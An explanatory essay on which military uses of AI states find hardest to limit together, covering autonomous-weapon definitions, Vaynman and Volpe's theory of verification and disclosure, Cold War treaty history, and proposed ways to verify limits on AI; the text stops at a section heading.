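# Which military uses of AI are hardest for states to limit together, and how to tell

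## The military uses of AI and what a mutual limit on them would be

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide weapons, pick out targets, sift intelligence, watch for missile launches and break into computer networks. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to limit some of these uses together, mostly in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. One difficulty is that two drones can have the same airframe, camera and explosive charge and differ only in their software. One flies to its area, marks a vehicle on an operator's screen and circles until the operator approves the strike. The other flies to the same area, finds a vehicle that fits a stored description and attacks it without anyone's approval. The two would look identical in a photograph, and a technician could turn either into the other with a software update.

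Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders cannot easily observe how a military AI system reaches its decisions, and that a "smart" weapon may look a lot like a "dumb" one of the same kind. So two rival states might both prefer a world without self-directed drones, yet each might build them for fear that the other already has. A coordination barrier is whatever stops states from reaching or keeping a mutual limit that each would prefer to unrestricted use by all.

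### What states agree to when they agree to a limit

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly, as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of certain weapons. The definition also covers agreements about particular features or applications of a weapon, or the means of delivering it. States have set limits at very different stages of a weapon's development and use.

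Some treaties limit access to the technology itself, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Others limit possession. The states that banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions all know how to make them, but have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile them. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited how many long-range nuclear weapons each side could have. States can also restrict where a weapon goes, as they did when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of space. They can also restrict what soldiers do with a technology. A protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows many other uses of lasers.

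Any of these could apply to the two drones. Governments might forbid the software that lets a drone choose its own target, cap the number of armed drones, keep them a certain distance from a border, or permit them everywhere as long as a person approves each strike. The other side would have something different to check in each case.

Limits also vary in form. A treaty is legally binding, but states may also honour a political pledge that has no legal force, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which members limit exports of certain classes of missile. A limit can also be tacit, with nothing signed. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

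Here, restraint means not building, deploying or using a capability that a state could have. A state can show restraint alone, as Germany did in the First World War when it recalled its sawback bayonet. A mutual limit is restraint that two or more states accept on condition that the others do too. Sometimes they state the condition explicitly. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country failed to comply.

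A government's rules for its own forces are therefore not a mutual limit, however strict they are. The best-known rules on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), are of this kind. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before American forces develop or field them. No other state has to do anything in return, and the US government can change the directive at any time. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

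Defection means breaking a mutual limit, openly or in secret. For example, a state could fire a banned weapon in public view, or it could promise to require a person's approval for every drone strike and then secretly load software that doesn't require it.

Verification means establishing whether another state is keeping to a limit. Inspectors do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bans on mines and cluster munitions involve no formal inspections, but members have to be open about getting rid of their stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear agreements of the 1970s, SALT I, SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by national technical means. These are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to check on others without their help. They work well on large, fixed objects such as missile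 silos.

### Five uses

**Weapons that select and attack on their own.** The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Examples include a self-directed drone and a warship's gun that the crew switches on when missiles are coming in too fast for anyone to aim at them one by one. The gun is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can switch it off, because it needs no further input to pick and hit a target.

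A **decision-support system** is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who decides whether to follow the recommendation. For example, a program might compare drone video with intercepted phone calls and give an officer a list of twenty buildings, ranked by how likely each is to hold a rocket launcher. The officer chooses three, and the aircraft that bombs them may be forty years old and carry no AI.

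**Surveillance and intelligence analysis** software produces information that people can use for many purposes. It might count the ships in a foreign harbour from satellite images, translate thousands of radio messages, or follow one face across a city's cameras. The ship count could equally help a state plan an attack, enforce sanctions, or check that a neighbour is keeping to a naval treaty.

**Nuclear warning and launch decisions.** Early-warning software analyzes satellite and radar data to estimate whether a flash is a missile launch or something harmless. A program closer to the launch decision could draw up options for a president who has a few minutes to choose. In the most extreme case, a machine could start a launch without a human order. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review included a statement on human control over nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre count this statement among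 American efforts to shape how other states think about military AI.

**Cyber operations.** A cyber operation uses code to enter, spy on or disrupt someone else's computers. An officer might direct an AI system to break into the network that schedules an enemy's military trains. The system would look for a flaw, write a program to exploit it, and move from one machine to the next. A state can also use the same skill to find flaws in its own network so that its engineers can repair them.

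### Where the human stands

People remain involved in all five cases, but at different points. With target-recommendation software, a person must approve a strike before it happens. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes earlier, when someone activates it and sets where it will operate, for how long and against what. A cyber operation can follow the same pattern, with an officer authorising the target network and the software then acting too quickly for anyone to review its steps. Intelligence analysis goes to people, often a great many, who use it to make later decisions, and any harm comes through those decisions. In a nuclear crisis, the software informs a very small number of people at the top of the state, who have little time to question its output.

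Whether a weapon is autonomous or directed by a person depends on who selects the target. The Department of Defense classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Choosing only a general type of target, such as any tank of a given model, does not qualify, because the weapon then selects which tank to attack.

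UN negotiators have agreed on nearly the same description. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a characterisation by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it and analyses it phrase by phrase. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that the wording refers to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

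Suppose a third drone carried both kinds of software and a switch between them. On the chair's reading, it would seem to be an autonomous weapon even if its crew approved every shot. The Pentagon goes by intended use instead, and requires no senior review of a system it intends to use only semi-autonomously.

The UN wording also makes the five uses harder to tell apart. Modern forces connect sensors, analytical programs and weapons in networks, and the sensor that finds the target and the weapon that fires may change from one attack to the next. As EJIL: Talk! points out, a literal reading could count analytical software as part of a weapon system merely because it can feed data to one. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded, for instance, a military weather station whose data is useful to a missile battery but not needed for it to fire.

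Human control, then, is broader than pressing a button. It means that people decide what force a system may use, against what and within what bounds, and that they can stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts three days before they finished, lists what the draft then on the table included under this heading:

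- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and take account of ethical concerns;
- restrictions on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the system.

A weapon could meet every item on that list and still choose its own targets within bounds set by a commander. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks makes the related objection that the popular phrase "human in the loop" suggests continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, since nobody steers an artillery shell after firing it.

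Governments accept the phrase "human control" more readily than any one interpretation of it. Turkey told the experts that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. At the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control for itself. The conference met in November 2026 and agreed to more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether any eventual measure would be legally binding.

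### Why "military AI" is too broad to limit

A limit on military AI as a whole, without these distinctions, would be too vague and too broad. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses that mostly comes from private companies and research laboratories. A rule of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about which programs count as AI. It would also cover software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes. They write that such a ban would be like 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". Even governments that wanted to ban military industrialization would have struggled to separate it from civilian industry.

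Governments of that period instead singled out particular industrial products, including submarines, balloons, poison gas and exploding bullets, with mixed results. The laser protocol was narrower still, since it banned one purpose for lasers and did not limit their power. Proposals on AI can be just as specific. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It would still let states use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The proposal would therefore split one of the five uses into a prohibited part and a permitted part.

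The study of older weapons suggests what to ask about each use. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". They then consider whether states can be clear about the limit, whether they can comply with it, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them have to join. Much of this comes down to three tests:

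- Could other states see a violation, either with their own satellites and intelligence or through inspectors?
- What would a state gain by breaking the limit, and how soon?
- Is there a line that every side would recognise as the same line, and that enough of the states that matter would accept?

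## Whether a violation can be seen, and what an inspection would give away

A state that suspects a rival of breaking a limit can ask to send inspectors. The rival may refuse even if it is complying, because inspectors who come to count one kind of weapon may learn a good deal about the others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use this conflict to explain which weapons states can limit together. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it makes either side easier to attack. Some technologies allow agreements that meet both requirements, while others make this almost impossible. Their theory isolates the effect of technology, and they accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too.

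### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every military technology has civilian uses or close civilian relatives. Vaynman and Volpe use the word distinguishability for how easily an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing the military or the civilian kind. They judge it by four attributes:

- Physical features. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. Some lethal biological agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.
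- Development path. Military and civilian versions may come out of the same factories by the same methods, or out of quite different ones.
- Deployment pattern. In the 1970s the superpowers kept military missiles in underground silos at isolated ranges, and launched civilian rockets from pads above ground.
- Speed of conversion. The longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

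They then give each technology an overall rating of high or low, using their judgement where the attributes conflict.

This definition needs widening for AI because Vaynman and Volpe compare military uses with civilian ones, while many proposed limits on AI would separate one military use from another. Here, distinguishability means how easily an observer can tell a forbidden military use from permitted uses of the same technology, including other military ones. The two drones described earlier are hard to tell apart on every attribute, because they differ only in their software and could come from the same factory and fly from the same base.

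Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a state's forces and economy. Its two attributes are the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, which is the cost of making and fielding one more unit. Nuclear technology is expensive and has a few important uses, usually at separate sites. Small drones are cheap, and armies, farmers and builders all use them. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Artillery, for example, is common in armies but has little civilian use beyond avalanche control.

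Integration affects how much inspectors learn by accident. If states agreed to limit armed drones, inspectors might visit a commercial drone factory to make sure it wasn't secretly building them. They might find out how many military drones the country could produce in a war, which buildings an enemy should bomb to stop production, and how the company designs its power systems. At an air base, they would also see whatever else stood near the drones. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting military secrets, and almost as much about protecting commercial ones.

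### Four zones

Each property constrains an agreement in a different way. Low distinguishability creates a detection constraint, because states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation. High integration creates a disclosure constraint, because each inspection reveals more information. The combinations of high and low levels of each property give four zones.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
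|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: states can see violations, and inspections reveal little else. Best prospects. | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections but can afford them. Modest prospects. |
| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint: inspections are risky, but states can often do without them. Modest prospects. | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and cannot afford them. Worst prospects. |

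States can usually work around one constraint. If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but the technology is isolated, they can open a narrow set of facilities to thorough inspection. If it is widespread but its uses are easy to tell apart, they can rely on their own satellites and spies, or allow inspectors in only at certain times and places. In the dead zone, where a technology is widespread and its uses are hard to tell apart, thorough inspections would reveal too much, while limiting inspectors' access would make violations harder to detect.

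### The test on 29 episodes

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for weapons, since the industrial revolution, and arrived at 24, from machine guns to satellites. They split five of these into two periods each because the technology had changed so much over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated the technology and looked at whether states had reached an agreement, how states verified it, and what negotiators had worried about.

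| Zone | Episodes | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | Both |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 3: early biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear technology |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | All 16, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated powers |
| Dead zone | 5 | 1: biological weapons after 1953, without verification |

States reached some kind of agreement in 21 of the 24 cases outside the dead zone and in one of the five inside it. The four dead-zone cases without an agreement are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970.

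Drones show how a technology can become hard to limit. Early military drones such as the American Predator had no real civilian counterpart, and in 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of the larger ones. In 2006 the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Cheap civilian models multiplied, and military and civilian drones came to look alike. By 2012 the export rules covered only 7 percent of drone systems, according to Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, and proposals for new limits failed.

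The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the only treaty in the dead zone, gives little reason to expect agreements there to work. It bans developing and possessing biological weapons, but its drafters left out verification, partly because the Soviet Union would have found on-site inspection unacceptably intrusive. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty on a large scale, and other states struggled to detect the violations. The United States had signed partly because it had already decided to end its own programme and saw little reason for Moscow to cheat. Negotiators later tried to add a verification protocol, but failed in 2002.

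Five cases is a small sample, and some are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary mentions no proposal to limit them. They treat early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, two other technologies without agreements, as neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits.

Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of chemical and biological weapons raises a bigger problem. They rate both as hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration, yet they place chemical weapons under the detection constraint and modern biological weapons in the dead zone. They explain that they chose between the zones by asking whether military or commercial concerns weighed more in the negotiations. That comes close to sorting the cases by their results. If they had put chemical weapons in the dead zone, it would contain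 a treaty with intrusive inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

They reply that the two industries differed in ways an observer could have seen beforehand. Chemical manufacturing was a mature business that governments already inspected at home, and by the 1990s it had few secrets that would help a competitor much. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and guarding them closely. This reply seems fair, but it means that how much an inspection gives away depends on the value of the secrets as well as on how widely the technology is used. Even under the chemical treaty, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, no member has ever used the most intrusive tool, a "challenge inspection" that one member can demand of another.

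### Long-range rockets

Technologies that changed zones are better evidence than a count of treaties because the same governments dealt with the same technology before and after the change. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so a rocket built to launch a satellite could also carry a warhead. The United States therefore asked for extensive inspections, which would require each side to declare its rocket factories, announce every launch, let observers examine the vehicle beforehand and explain what each space booster was for. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

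By the early 1970s, American analysts could easily tell space launchers from missiles. Space launchers had become larger, still burned liquid fuel, and left from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers moved them into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides limited their long-range missiles in the SALT agreements.

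Other historians credit better satellites, the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, or the Soviet Union's having caught up in nuclear forces. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these made a deal more attractive, but point out that American intelligence analysts in 1971 attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets themselves. The 1962 estimate also supports their view, because analysts had already located the sites and still could not tell the programmes apart. But Vaynman and Volpe also write in their appendix that improving satellites made the differences in deployment easier to see, so the satellites and the differences between the rockets probably both contributed.

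The 1964 failure also fits the table imperfectly. Vaynman and Volpe class it as a detection problem with a technology that was fairly safe to inspect, but American officials privately worried that inspections might reveal details of their warheads and of the devices that help missiles get through defences. They concluded that opening such factories to inspectors would not be in the American interest, and might not have carried out their own proposal. Inspecting even a technology with very few uses can evidently expose secrets that a state is unwilling to reveal.

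### Anti-satellite weapons

Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and their orbits and radio signals often revealed their purpose. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. American officials thought their own intelligence could detect a violation large enough to matter. They also saw little incentive to cheat, because ordinary missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively.

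In the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. A vehicle that can reach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Satellites also came to be used for navigation, weather forecasting, shipping and guiding conventional weapons, so an inspection would expose far more than before. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. They in turn suspected that some Soviet satellites concealed weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was "impossible to verify" because systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It said inspections might help but would create an "unacceptable risk" of disclosing secret information.

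The superpowers reached agreements on missiles while failing to reach one on satellites, which suggests that Cold War politics is not a better explanation for these failures. They signed SALT II in June 1979, during the first round of anti-satellite talks, and a treaty on shorter-range missiles in 1987, as the last round was getting under way.

A government that dislikes a treaty may use verification as an excuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that opponents can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. The 1984 report could be an example. The private records from 1977 and 1978 are more convincing evidence that verification was a real obstacle, because the Carter administration wanted a verifiable ban and its own officials still thought verification would be extremely difficult.

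Vaynman and Volpe look for formal agreements, so they do not count the superpowers' tacit restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons as a success. The dead zone may therefore rule out treaties more reliably than it rules out mutual limits in general.

### Inspections that states accepted

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of any technology in the data. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and most of the steps toward a weapon look peaceful. A country gets closer to a bomb as its stock of material grows. In 1967 an American official observed that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but usually could not determine what went on inside it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

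Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these inspectors because the visits gave away little. Someone who knows everything about a country's reactors still knows almost nothing about its tanks, aircraft or war plans. West Germany, for example, complained that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal nuclear know-how from West German industry, but didn't mention any danger to its armed forces. German officials also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that Germany was not building a bomb.

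Some scholars attribute the treaty to pressure from the superpowers, which wanted to stop the bomb from spreading and could coerce or reward smaller states. That may explain why countries joined, but not why they could tolerate inspection, which is the narrower point the theory addresses.

When a weapon was widespread but easy to recognise, states limited what inspectors could see or did without inspections. The naval powers of the 1920s limited their battleships without inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Shorter-range missiles had more uses and were kept closer to other forces than intercontinental ones, and officials on both sides feared that inspectors would study neighbouring weapons and factories. The two sides agreed to highly intrusive inspections for a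 fixed period, after which each would rely on its own intelligence.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the numbers of weapons including combat aircraft and armoured vehicles. Tanks are easy to distinguish from civilian vehicles, but they are small, mobile and easy to hide, so the members needed inspections to count them. The members restricted when and where inspectors could go.

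Under both treaties, inspectors could recognise a forbidden missile by its type and could count tanks, but a limit on AI might not cover anything so visible. The ratings in the data measure how easily observers could tell military equipment from civilian equipment. They are much less useful for judging how easily observers could tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one that looks the same. Violations of a rule about which software a drone runs could therefore be harder to detect than the drone's rating suggests.

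### Why they expect limits on military AI to fail

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI and predict "insurmountable challenges". The argument has five steps:

1. Military AI systems will probably look like their civilian counterparts, with any signs of their purpose buried in source code.
2. To check on a rival, a state would therefore need access to the inner workings of the rival's systems.
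3. AI is set to spread through armed forces and economies, because it improves so many other technologies.
4. Even a limited look at one algorithm could thus reveal something about other weapons or commercial products, so states will refuse to allow it.
5. AI therefore belongs in the dead zone, and efforts to control its military uses will fail even after states come to understand the technology better.

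The second and fourth steps have some independent support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nuclear inspectors work without seeing much of the valuable research behind a weapon. By contrast, inspectors of AI might have to examine code, chips or trained models to catch some violations, and nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for doing that.

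The fifth step does not follow from the first four, because it assumes that states will insist on verification. They did not insist on it for the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 or the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. American officials accepted both without inspections, partly because they thought cheating would bring little benefit. They were badly wrong about the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a reason for caution, but states can still agree to a limit without being able to detect violations if breaking it would gain them little.

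### AI was not in the data

Vaynman and Volpe studied only complete weapons and weapon platforms. They excluded components, technologies that enable or improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production. In their conclusion, they describe AI as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities", so their rule would have excluded it. In the appendix, they rate twelve examples of excluded technologies, including semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers, but not AI.

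Vaynman and Volpe defend the rule as a precaution against biasing the results in the theory's favor. Ten of the twelve examples would have landed in the dead zone, and states have never agreed to limit any of those ten, so including them would have made the results look stronger. But the two also explain that the absence of agreements there means little, because states had almost nothing to gain from jointly restricting electricity or engines. The same reasoning applies to "AI" as a category. States have hardly ever wanted limits on such technologies, so the historical record cannot show that limits fail when states do want them.

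The best reply is that the prediction rests on a mechanism, which negotiators in the anti-satellite talks themselves described. The data also include two of the technologies most similar to AI: cyber weapons, which consist of code, and drones, many of which now depend on it. Both fall in the dead zone. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons as early as 1996. Russia then repeatedly took disarmament proposals to the United Nations, and the United States opposed them. A consensus there in 2021 produced only non-binding norms without verification. The forecast for AI is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from two or three similar cases, but they support it much less strongly than 29 episodes would.

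### One use at a time

The forecast also treats AI as a single technology, though Vaynman and Volpe don't treat other general-purpose technologies that way. Armies use chemicals in fuel, explosives and advanced materials, so chemistry as a whole is highly integrated, but the low military rating in the data is for chemical warfare agents, which only a few specialised units handled. Lasers appear only as weapons, and states agreed to ban the ones designed to blind people. Vaynman and Volpe exclude information technology as too general but include its use for breaking into computers, which they classify as cyber weapons.

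This method would give different military uses of AI different ratings. Software that drafts launch options for a president would serve a handful of people in an isolated part of the armed forces, much like other nuclear equipment. A targeting program that draws on every drone, radio intercept and satellite image an army collects would be close to the opposite extreme. The launch software might fall under the detection constraint, and the targeting program in the dead zone.

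Defenders of the forecast can answer that narrowing a limit reduces integration more than it improves distinguishability. Cyber weapons are already a narrow category, and they are still hard to tell from the tools companies use to test their own security. If an army builds its launch-planning and logistics software on the same underlying model, an inspector who examines one learns about the other. These are good reasons to expect trouble with any limit that depends on reading code, but they don't show that every use of AI belongs in the dead zone. For some uses, the rating will depend on engineering choices that armed forces have yet to make.

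Later work has mostly looked for parts of AI that are easier to see. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It suggests that states bargain over areas where military and civilian uses remain easier to tell apart, for example by restricting the platforms that carry AI-enabled weapons. Other states could count these platforms, but the limit would also cover platforms directed by humans. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that a limit on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could.

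Daley considers the large computing clusters on which companies train advanced models, and places them between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is a big industrial site with thousands of chips, a heavy power supply and cooling equipment, so outsiders can find it. But the same machines may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and weapons programmes. Inspectors confirming the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Such an agreement would leave every battlefield use of AI unrestricted.

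Daley's answer to the disclosure problem is "filterability". The monitoring system would separate the one fact inspectors need from everything else they might learn, and the inspected state could check what the system had collected and kept. The idea builds on Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which examined how new technologies, including AI, affect arms control. If filterability worked, a widespread technology could be safe to inspect, and the dead zone would shrink. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether a determined state could defeat it.

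Better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. Analytical software that spots a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records that a rival stored years earlier. A state that fears this will hand over less data. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which revives the original fear. How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice, as it was in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour, which others can observe without inspecting the software, though only after the damage is done.

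## Ways to check a limit on AI, and what each leaves unseen

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The missiles carried different warheads, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements like this one and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, which underlie most current AI, do not yet have methods whose results all experts would accept.

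Even a perfect inspection of the software could soon be out of date. If inspectors confirmed that a drone could not attack without an operator's approval, its owner could install different software on that drone and thousands of others the next day. Scharre and Lamberth note that this is far easier than building more missiles or enrichment plants. Armed forces already change their weapons this way. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, cites the American F-22 fighter, which could fire newer weapons and identify targets better after a software update. Israel can add functions to its F-35s without changing the aircraft's central program. A state could therefore remove a forbidden function shortly before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

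Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways to check a limit on AI. States could inspect the software, limit physical features that outsiders can see, set rules for how AI systems behave, or control the chips and computing sites that AI depends on.

### Inspecting systems and code

Inspectors would need access to the weapon and its software, and even then they might not learn much. Programmers write code that people can read, but a finished drone usually carries a version translated into machine instructions. Lueck explains that the translation destroys information, which makes it hard to reconstruct the original code. If the drone learned to recognise targets from examples, its rules consist of thousands or millions of numbers, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular decision.

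Inspectors also can't count software as they count missiles. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, expect checks on AI to resemble those on chemicals and biology, where inspectors assess risks and make spot checks. They see a further obstacle with decision-support systems. Inspectors would have no standard to test these systems against, because states have not agreed how explainable or predictable they should be.

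Cryptography might let inspectors check some facts about a program without reading it. In the protocol set out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a model's owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model produces an answer, the owner commits in the same way to all the intermediate values in its calculation. The inspector then asks about selected values and checks that they are consistent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related system for customers of AI companies. The company records codes for each block of the calculation, and the customer recomputes some blocks inside a protected part of a processor. If the company has secretly swapped in another model, the codes won't match.

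Both protocols check whether a particular answer came from a particular model. An arms inspector would also need to know that the declared model obeys the limit and that the drone will keep running it. Continuous monitoring could in principle detect a change of software. Another idea is to build the limit into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting tamper-resistant devices to the AI chips in drones, so that a state could make binding promises about what the drones will do. The paper calls this "still quite speculative" and leaves open whether anyone can translate arms control commitments into rules that a device can check.

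Inspectors could in theory examine the software behind any of the five uses. States would probably accept this most readily for isolated nuclear launch software and least readily for cyber operations. Showing an inspector a program that breaks into computers would reveal the flaw it exploits, and a rival who learned of the flaw could fix it.

### Records that a person authorised each attack

In 2013 two physicists proposed giving up on proving what a weapon is able to do. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option, and expected armed forces to reject the attempt as too intrusive. They suggested that states instead prove, after each attack, that a person had ordered it. Together with Altmann's later refinements, the scheme works like this:

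1. The control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the order to attack. The station also sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs the time of firing.
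4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes periodically, and the state keeps the full records.
5. Months later, the organisation chooses an attack, asks for the record and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record.

In *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), the organisation would check attacks picked at random or those that raised suspicion, usually within about a year. The recorded times should show that the order came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with the station. A drone that destroys itself on impact would send its data to the station beforehand. An enemy who stole the organisation's whole database would get only meaningless characters.

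A random sample could be small even in a war with many drone strikes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a similar check on data centres. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one, however many records there are. Such checks would probably catch a state that cheated regularly, but they might miss one that cheated only in a single important battle.

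The sample can only include attacks that left a record. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but a hidden, unregistered drone would leave no hashes. The sample can reveal that someone changed or withheld a record, but not that the record was false from the start. A state might film an operator pretending to choose a target that software had chosen, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult. A state could also prepare an autonomous mode in peacetime, keep perfect records for years, and switch the mode on when it decided to abandon the limit.

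The scheme would suit remotely operated weapons best, and could extend to strikes that a decision-support system recommends. In both cases, its records would show that a person approved the attack, but not how carefully. An officer who accepted a hundred recommendations in an hour without question would leave a hundred valid records. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to prevent this by requiring commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. A check made months after a nuclear launch would be too late to be useful.

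Altmann writes that armed forces already record remote attacks routinely, and that the software needed to keep such records is widely used. The complete scheme is still a proposal, and in 2024 Altmann called for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of ways to cheat. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a 2026 international conference on military AI recommended that militaries document their decisions when they use automated weapons. Unless an outside body holds the hashes, a government could rewrite those documents before showing them to anyone.

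### Limiting what outsiders can see

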